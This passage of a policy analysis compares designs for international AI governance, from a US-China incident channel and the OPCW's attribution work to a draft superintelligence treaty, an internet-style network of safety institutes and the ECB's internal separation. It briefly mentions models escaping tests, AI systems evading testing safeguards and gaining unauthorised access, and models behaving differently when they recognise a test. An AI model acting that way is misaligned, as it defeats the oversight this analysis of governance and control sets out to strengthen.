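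In announcing the channel, the White House referred to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government referred to "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The difference may be only in vocabulary, but neither side had explained what an incident was. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

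Leaving chips out of the proposal was a small step towards separating reports from punishment. But no equivalent of NASA stands between the two countries. The US government would receive China's alerts, and it also decides which chips China may buy. In mid-November, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official deciding whether to report an escaped model might reasonably wonder if the report would be used to justify further restrictions. American officials might fear that sending an alert would reveal what their most advanced models can do.

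These fears are probably weakest when a country expects the other side to notice the incident anyway. If an escaped model is already attacking foreign computers, the country gains little by staying silent, and a quick explanation may prevent retaliation. The channel could therefore work for visible emergencies but carry almost no reports of near misses. Bessent also wanted the November dialogue to share testing methods (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), which would let the two sides exchange something useful without admitting a failure.

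*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create these centers, which operate around the clock. They mostly send routine notices, such as advance warning of missile launches, in agreed formats. Because most messages are routine, staff use the system regularly, and sending a message does not imply wrongdoing.

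The history of nuclear notices supports keeping AI alerts out of broader agreements. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notices it required. Russia said it would continue to give notice of ballistic missile launches, which a separate 1988 agreement covers. If the United States and China put AI alerts into an agreement that also covers trade or chips, a dispute over either could end the alerts too.

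### Naming who used chemical weapons

An investigation can also establish what happened without saying who did it. For years, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on these weapons, investigated attacks in Syria this way. Its Fact-Finding Mission, created in 2014, could report whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a separate body, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, to identify those responsible. In October 2017 the Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed attempts to renew the Mechanism's mandate, and it closed that November.

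In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria and Iran were among those opposed. The organisation had usually decided by consensus, but divided votes now became more common. That November, a budget that included money for the new work passed by 99 votes to 27, with Russia among those opposed.

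Naming culprits gives a guilty state a stronger reason to keep investigators out. Before 2018, the Syrian government could admit the Fact-Finding Mission and blame the rebels for whatever the mission found, but this became harder once another team in the same organisation might use the evidence against the government. Syria refused to recognise the new Investigation and Identification Team or let it visit the sites of attacks, so the team had to rely on evidence such as interviews, satellite images and samples from earlier investigations. It published four reports between 2020 and 2024. Three found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out chemical attacks, and the fourth blamed Islamic State.

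The timing of events suggests that attribution made the OPCW's other work harder. In April 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights. From around the same time, Syria refused a visa to one of the experts checking whether it had declared all its chemical weapons, and formal consultations on the subject stopped for more than two years. But Syria's declaration had been incomplete since 2013, so it had its own reasons to obstruct the experts. The Fact-Finding Mission had also been controversial before the new team published anything. Russia criticized the mission's report on the 2018 attack in Douma even though the report named no culprit.

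Despite these costs, the members had good reason to combine the functions, because separating them had already failed. The Joint Investigative Mechanism depended on the Security Council, where one permanent member could close it with a veto. No state has a veto in the OPCW. No member, including Russia and Syria, left the organisation over the decision, probably because leaving would have looked like admitting that it wanted chemical weapons.

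The OPCW also kept some internal separation. Its Fact-Finding Mission still decides whether an attack took place, and a different team investigates who was responsible. That team cannot punish anyone, so its reports are evidence for states and courts, much as evaluators' findings would be under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal.

An AI body could make a similar division, but it would first need to determine what kind of incident it was investigating. Under international aviation rules, accident investigators should aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. That approach would suit an incident in which a model escapes from a test. It would be less well suited to a deliberate attack, because victims will want to know who did it and an unnamed culprit can easily try again.

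Attribution may also be harder for AI than for chemical weapons. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so identifying the model may do little to identify who used it. A technical team could report which model was involved and how the attack worked, and leave the accusation to a second team with access to other evidence. If the second team were wrong, the first might keep some of its credibility.

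### Findings that nobody has to act on

A body that only finds facts is safer from these pressures, but governments can also ignore it more easily. In 2015 the members of the climate treaty asked the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5 °C of global warming. When the report was ready in 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the annual climate conference "welcome" the report's findings, so the conference welcomed only its "timely completion". Naming culprits does not guarantee action either. After the OPCW blamed Syria for chemical attacks, its members took away Syria's vote, but Russia's veto made Security Council sanctions very unlikely.

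The UN's arrangements for AI carry this risk. The Panel makes no recommendations, the Dialogue negotiates nothing, and no state has to respond to either. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise found the Geneva session abstract and the way forward unclear.

Giving the Panel power to make rules would bring back the conflicts that the separation avoids. A duty to answer the Panel would be a milder remedy. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate anyone. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department's agencies. The department can refuse the Board's recommendations, but the law requires it to reply to each one in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will act and, if not, why.

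A treaty can also require its members to review their rules when new evidence arrives. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer obliges governments to reassess their controls at least every four years, using reports from separate expert panels. The governments, not the panels, decide what the controls should be, and they have tightened them several times.

The Dialogue's session in May 2027 will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both UN bodies. Governments could use that review to extend the Dialogue and to promise written answers to the Panel's main findings. One finding in the Panel's first report is that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. A government could answer by explaining what it is doing about the gap,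 or why it thinks the Panel is wrong. Neither answer would require the Panel to recommend a policy or the Dialogue to negotiate one.

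## Do current AI proposals choose one body, several, or one body with separated parts?

Recent proposals for AI include all three arrangements. A group of mostly European leaders has suggested a single institution, four researchers have drafted a treaty for an organisation with several divisions under a council of great powers, and other writers prefer or expect a network of bodies. Few of the proposals explain why particular jobs belong together, so readers have to infer some of the reasoning from the powers each body would have.

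### One institution with three jobs

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* with 20 other leaders. They ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

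The leaders say that AI systems have recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and that scientists and executives fear development will outpace our ability to manage the risks. These are reasons for more oversight, but not for giving one institution all three jobs. The best argument for combining the jobs is probably that they depend on the same definition. Someone has to define what counts as a dangerous capability, check whether a model has it, and call a meeting if it does. If three bodies used slightly different definitions, a government that wanted to avoid the meeting could cite whichever suited it.

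The institution would be less powerful than it sounds. If its role is to "enable" verification, it might only approve evaluators and publish methods, without testing any models itself. In the same call, the leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access. They also ask governments and regional organisations to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Much of the testing and some of the standard-setting would therefore happen outside the institution. The leaders do not propose that it punish anyone or distribute technology, although they want every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

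They also leave the third job vague. They do not say who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or what states would have to do once they met. If the institution's staff decided, they would be applying a standard their colleagues had written, with every member government watching. If the states decided, a government might deny that a model from one of its own companies was dangerous.

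The 22 original signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China, whose companies build most of the leading models. Without those two countries, the institution would depend mainly on its members' markets for leverage. At the Barbados summit in November, according to allAfrica, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of a similar appeal, the Paris Call for AI Security. National governments could enforce such a condition, so the institution would not need to.

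### What Guterres asked for

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Two months later in Barbados, he made a less specific request of his own, asking states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). When he announced the summit's joint appeal, he asked states only to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to allAfrica.

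A framework could be a treaty, a set of voluntary principles, or an agreement between existing bodies, so it need not involve a new organisation. "Oversight" could mean an inspectorate, a committee that reviews national regulators, or licensed private auditors. Guterres did not say whether the overseers would check companies or governments, or whether the people who wrote the safety measures could also check compliance.

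His remarks to the Security Council the next day did not settle this either. According to Xinhua, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and said states should use the UN's existing Panel and Dialogue to build cooperation. He added that AI companies should be accountable, as the makers of aviation, medicine and nuclear technology are. But governments oversee those three industries differently. ICAO writes standards and audits states, national regulators approve most medicines, and the IAEA inspects nuclear material but cannot compel anyone to follow its reactor safety standards.

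Guterres may have been vague on purpose. He said in Barbados that there is no single model for how countries should deal with AI risks (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). He wanted them to cooperate through comparable evaluations, shared terms and lessons from serious accidents, all of which a network could provide as well as an agency. He insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead. However, he leaves office at the end of December 2026, and states had not yet chosen his successor in late November, so someone else will have to turn his request into a design.

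### A treaty run by two powers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much more detailed design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until people know how to make it safe. The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than developers used for near-frontier models in 2025, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

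A Coalition Technical Body would do most of the work. The draft gives it seven divisions:

- tracking AI chips and their manufacture
- checking how people use the chips
- controlling dangerous research
- gathering information from states and whistleblowers
- technical reviews
- administration and finance
- legal matters and compliance

Between them, these divisions would write detailed rules, monitor compliance and evaluate models. The technical body could also order a pause in a training run if a model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would appoint the body's Director-General, adopt its budget, approve surprise inspections and rule on violations.

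Scher and colleagues say they centralise only the functions that have to be centralised. They want limits on AI research, development and deployment to be set in one place, and a technical body that can decide quickly. They keep the Council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer states have to consent. They also doubt that the United States or China would trust anyone else's inspectors. Each would therefore run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced.

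The technical body's divisions would not be well protected from each other. They would share one budget and one Director-General, who could create or disband technical divisions. If the reviewers kept finding that the body's own thresholds were too high, the Director-General could close their division. The draft more clearly separates the technical body, which finds facts and proposes rules, from the Council, which makes political decisions. But even this separation is fairly weak, because any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

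The veto would matter most when the United States or China was under suspicion. China could veto a pause in a Chinese training run. The Council also approves surprise inspections by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it.

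The two powers would have other ways to protect themselves. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a run above 10²² calculations before it started, so either country could block it. Each would also have its own intelligence. As a last resort, the draft permits a state to sabotage or attack facilities that are developing superintelligence, and the Council would review the action. The veto therefore moves much of the enforcement from the organisation to individual states, which is dangerous. But without a veto, neither power would be likely to join a body that its rival could turn against it.

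Less politically sensitive changes would have a time limit. The Director-General could immediately lower a training threshold if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This allows a quick response but prevents one official from making permanent rules alone.

Scher and colleagues expect that governments would spread these measures over several agreements. They point to nuclear weapons, where one treaty established the IAEA, another limited the spread of weapons, and others cut the superpowers' arsenals. The single organisation in their draft might therefore become several.

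### A network modelled on the internet

*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) replies directly to the Finnish and Norwegian call. Komaitis considers the call's demands for testing, standards and incident reporting essential, but thinks the proposed institution "deserves more thought". He worries most that too few organisations can independently test a frontier model, so governments may have to regulate companies using evidence that the companies supply. A new institution would not solve this problem by itself, because it would need the same scarce experts.

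He would build expertise in many countries and then connect it, as happened with the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numerical addresses that networks use, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers. None of them runs the internet, and their roles developed gradually as new problems appeared.

Internet security is a closer parallel to AI safety. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. A coordination centre followed, but it did not become a world authority on computer security. Companies, countries and universities set up their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them, so a team that found a weakness in one network could warn the others.

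Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to work in a similar way. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice dangers in a local language that one in California would miss, while common methods would make their results comparable. He acknowledges that the institutes would need shared standards, secure ways to exchange sensitive information, controlled access to models, and an accreditation system to show which of them can handle frontier systems safely. Somebody would have to run that accreditation system, so even his network would need something like a central body for that function.

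He also admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. A more serious difference may be that network owners have a strong reason to follow internet standards, because a network that ignores them has trouble exchanging data with others. An AI developer that skips a safety test loses nothing technically and may release its model sooner. Internet governance was also partly centralised, since the US government supervised the central list of domain names until 2016. A network of institutes could produce better evidence than a single institution, but governments would still have to make developers act on it.

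### Many institutions by default

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick offer more of a forecast than a proposal. They expect a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. Their main examples are climate change, where treaties, scientific panels, funds and coalitions of cities all play a part, and cyberspace, which they treat as a warning about what happens when major powers disagree.

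They think this arrangement suits AI because several kinds of work, from explaining the science to regulating military uses, have to proceed at the same time. It also lets governments choose different members for different jobs. A body with universal membership might assess the evidence, a small coalition might handle work that requires trust, and another body might include companies as well as governments. Overlapping institutions can also begin with voluntary principles, without waiting years for a treaty.

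Functions that would otherwise fit well together may need different members, which is a reason to separate them. Evaluation and scientific assessment, for example, draw on similar expertise, but a government willing to share evidence with every UN member might show the inside of a secret model only to close allies. One organisation could manage this with restricted committees, although members outside the committees might resent paying for them.

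Klein and Patrick also describe two drawbacks. Nobody directs the whole system, so institutions may duplicate some work and leave other work undone, and it may be difficult to hold any government responsible. Rivals such as the United States and China may also engage in forum shopping or create competing bodies. Klein and Patrick suggest shared principles and wider participation on some issues. These might reduce the confusion, but principles alone would not stop a government from leaving a forum whose findings it disliked.

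Their forecast has held up fairly well. By late 2026, international AI governance included a UN panel and dialogue, a network of safety institutes, a planned organisation led by China, and a US-China channel for incidents. Their claim that the search for a single institution had faded was less accurate, since 22 leaders revived it in 2026. Governments may keep proposing one main body while building several smaller ones.

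### Keeping jobs apart inside one organisation

If governments do create a single body, they can use several tools to keep its functions apart.

| Tool | What it should prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | A director starves a job whose results are hard to see | Members can cut only the part they dislike |
| Separate heads | One manager quietly overrules another | Both may answer to the same council |
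| Separate staff | People judge their own work or that of close colleagues | Each side needs its own scarce specialists |
| Publication rights | A director or a member state buries a finding | Dangerous details and trade secrets still have to stay out |
| Information rules | Officials use facts given for one purpose to punish someone | People who need the facts may never see them |

The tools depend on each other. A head of evaluation with a separate budget is not very independent if the Director-General can dismiss them without giving a reason. Separate staff may also need limits on transfers to the other side, like those at Japan's nuclear regulator. A right to publish is often the easiest protection for outsiders to check. For example, the head of evaluation might have to publish a summary of every test within 30 days and be allowed to omit information only for a few listed reasons. Outsiders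 would then notice a missing summary, though they might never hear of a private order to soften one.

### The European Central Bank since 2014

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, is one of the strictest examples of internal separation. In November 2014, after a debt crisis had shown how badly some countries supervised their banks, the ECB also took charge of supervising the largest banks. Governments chose it partly because they could give it this job under the EU's existing treaties, without writing a new one.

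The two jobs can conflict, as critics of the Federal Reserve have argued. A central bank worried about inflation might raise interest rates too little in order to protect weak banks it supervises. It might also keep lending to a failing bank to hide its supervisors' mistakes.

EU law therefore requires the ECB to keep the two jobs apart. Supervisory staff have their own reporting lines. A Supervisory Board, made up mostly of national supervisors, prepares decisions about banks, and its chair may not sit on the Governing Council, which sets interest rates. Banks pay for their supervision through fees, and the ECB must list this spending separately in its budget.

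The separation is weaker at the top. Under the EU's treaties, the Governing Council has the final say over everything the ECB does, so the Supervisory Board can only propose decisions. A proposal takes effect unless the Governing Council objects within at most ten working days, or 48 hours in an emergency. The Council must give written reasons for any objection, and it must hold separate meetings, with separate agendas, for supervision and monetary policy. The supervisors have more protection than the technical body in the draft AI treaty would have, because one member cannot block a decision alone and proposals pass by default.

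The ECB also has rules about what each side may tell the other. The side that holds confidential information usually decides whether to release it, and the side that wants it must show a need to know. The Executive Board, which runs the ECB day to day, settles disputes. Supervisors can fairly easily share general analyses that do not identify individual banks, but sharing sensitive information about a particular bank requires higher-level approval. In an emergency, each side must pass on relevant confidential information without delay.

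### Has the separation worked?

As early as 2016, the European Court of Auditors reported that the ECB's Supervisory Board did not control its own budget or staffing, and that some departments served both monetary policy and banking supervision without clear rules for avoiding conflicts. Part of the weakness came from trying to keep the savings of a single organisation, since the ECB shared these departments to avoid paying for the same work twice.

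The ECB's later decisions give little sign that it sacrificed monetary policy to protect banks. In October 2022 it made the terms of some cheap loans less generous, which reduced banks' profits. On 16 March 2023, six days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States and while Credit Suisse was close to collapse, it raised interest rates by half a percentage point. But these decisions do not show that the separation rules made the difference. The US Federal Reserve, whose head of supervision also votes on interest rates, raised them on 22 March, though by only a quarter of a point. Large euro-area banks were also in reasonably good condition, so the ECB's choice was not very hard.

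Despite their separation, the Governing Council and the supervisors have acted together when they needed to. On 12 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Governing Council announced new lending to banks and the supervisors temporarily relaxed some capital requirements. During the Greek crisis of 2015, the Governing Council had to decide how much emergency lending to allow to Greek banks. Only solvent banks could receive it, and the Council relied on the supervisors' judgement that these banks were solvent. Rules that barred all communication between the two sides would have been dangerous in either case.

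The ECB's experience suggests that internal separation can last for more than a decade without paralysing an organisation. It is weaker evidence that an AI body could do the same, because the ECB operates under detailed EU law, with courts that can enforce the rules and a strong guarantee of independence from governments. Staff at an international AI body would probably have weaker legal protection, and its most powerful members could threaten to leave.

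### What the barriers cost

Rules that restrict information sharing can make both jobs harder to do well. In 1999, economists Joe Peek, Eric Rosengren and Geoffrey Tootell found that confidential ratings of American banks helped improve forecasts of inflation and unemployment. A central bank that kept those ratings entirely from the people who set interest rates would therefore have worse forecasts.

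However, much of the value in their study came from a summary figure, the share of the banking system in the weakest banks, and not from details about any one bank. The ECB's rules allow supervisors to share that kind of summary. The barrier does relatively little harm when one side needs totals and the sensitive information is mostly about individual cases.

An information barrier modelled on the ECB's would probably work well between AI evaluation and scientific assessment, because officials who assess global risks might need to know only that, for example, 12 of 40 models failed a certain test. It would cause much more difficulty between evaluation and standard-setting, because people who write a testing standard need the sensitive details.

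A need-to-know rule also has a basic flaw, because people cannot ask for a fact they do not know exists. If evaluators discovered that models behave differently when they recognise a test, the officials who monitor developers might not request the report because they would not know it mattered to them. Each side could give the other a list of its reports without their contents, or a small team could be cleared to read both sides' files and point out connections. That team would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to defeat the separation, so it should not make decisions for either side.

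Fully separate bodies can lose even more information. In 1998 Britain moved bank supervision from its central bank to a new Financial Services Authority. When the bank Northern Rock ran into trouble in 2007, the two institutions and the Treasury shared responsibility for the response, and a parliamentary committee later criticised the lack of clear leadership. Britain moved the supervision of banks' financial soundness back to the central bank in 2013.

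### When a model crosses a threshold

The differences between these designs are easiest to see in an example. Suppose an American company is training a model, and an evaluator finds that a version saved partway through can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, which exceeds an agreed danger threshold. The evaluator would probably tell the company, which might stop at once. The design matters most if the company disputes the result and continues training.

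Under the Finnish and Norwegian proposal, the evaluator would probably work outside the new institution. If the United States has joined, stopping the training would take three hand-offs: the evaluator would report to the institution, the institution would convene its member states, and the American government could then order the company to stop. If the United States has not joined, the members can restrict the model in their own countries and put pressure on the American government, but they cannot stop the training themselves.

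Suppression is easiest at the first step, where a company that controls the evaluator's contract or access may be able to delay the report. The head of the institution might also hesitate to call a meeting that would embarrass a powerful member, unless the rules made the meeting automatic.

The draft treaty has a shorter route, with only two hand-offs. The evaluator, an official of the technical body, would report to its leadership, which could order a pause. The United States and China would both be entitled to the full results, so neither could easily hide them from the other. But the United States could veto the pause, leaving China to protest, impose sanctions or consider harsher action. The two powers could also agree to keep the finding from everyone else, since other states have no general right to the results. The Director-General may release details to reduce the risk of human extinction,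 but that would mean defying both governments, which can dismiss the Director-General.

The draft deals less well with finished models. The technical body can order a pause in training runs, but its tests of finished models mainly help it decide whether to change the thresholds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their design focuses on preventing dangerous training, and that a model already capable of catastrophic harm would also require controls on its use.

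In Komaitis's network, the number of hand-offs depends on who finds the danger. If an evaluator at the American government's institute finds it, the institute tells its government, which orders the company to stop. If an evaluator at the British institute finds it, that institute has to convince the American one first, which adds a hand-off. The company could refuse to give the British institute the model, or the American government could ask it to wait, as the White House did in September 2026. Either institute's government might also classify the finding. The American government would still decide whether training continued, although other governments could keep the finished model off their markets.

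| Design | Who learns of the finding | Hand-offs before an order to stop | Who could suppress it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One institution (Finland and Norway) | The institution, then its members | 3 | The company; the head of the institution | The company's home government |
| One body with divisions (draft treaty) | The technical body, the United States and China | 2 | The two powers together, from everyone else | The technical body, unless either power vetoes |
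| A network (Komaitis) | One institute and its government, then perhaps others | 2 or 3 | The company; the institute's own government | The company's home government |

The draft treaty needs the fewest hand-offs, but a network could be more reliable than a single organisation even if each of its chains is longer. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose every hand-off has a 10% chance of failing because someone delays, doubts or buries the report. A chain of two hand-offs then works 81% of the time, and a chain of three about 73%. But if three institutes discover the danger independently, and each has its own chain of three hand-offs, at least one warning gets through about 98% of the time.

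That calculation assumes the chains fail independently. If all three institutes depend on the same company for access, one refusal stops every warning. If all three chains end with the same government, that government can ignore every report. A network needs several evaluators with a legal right to test the model, or it may still depend on a single member.

A single organisation could gain some of the same protection by changing its reporting rules. It could require its evaluator to send an urgent finding to the Director-General, the company's home government and at least two other governments at the same time. An emergency rule like the ECB's could override the usual barriers between departments. A pause could take effect automatically unless a majority of the council objected in writing within 48 hours, so that one state could not cancel it without explanation. The evaluator should leave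 out the instructions for making the virus, because each extra recipient could leak them.
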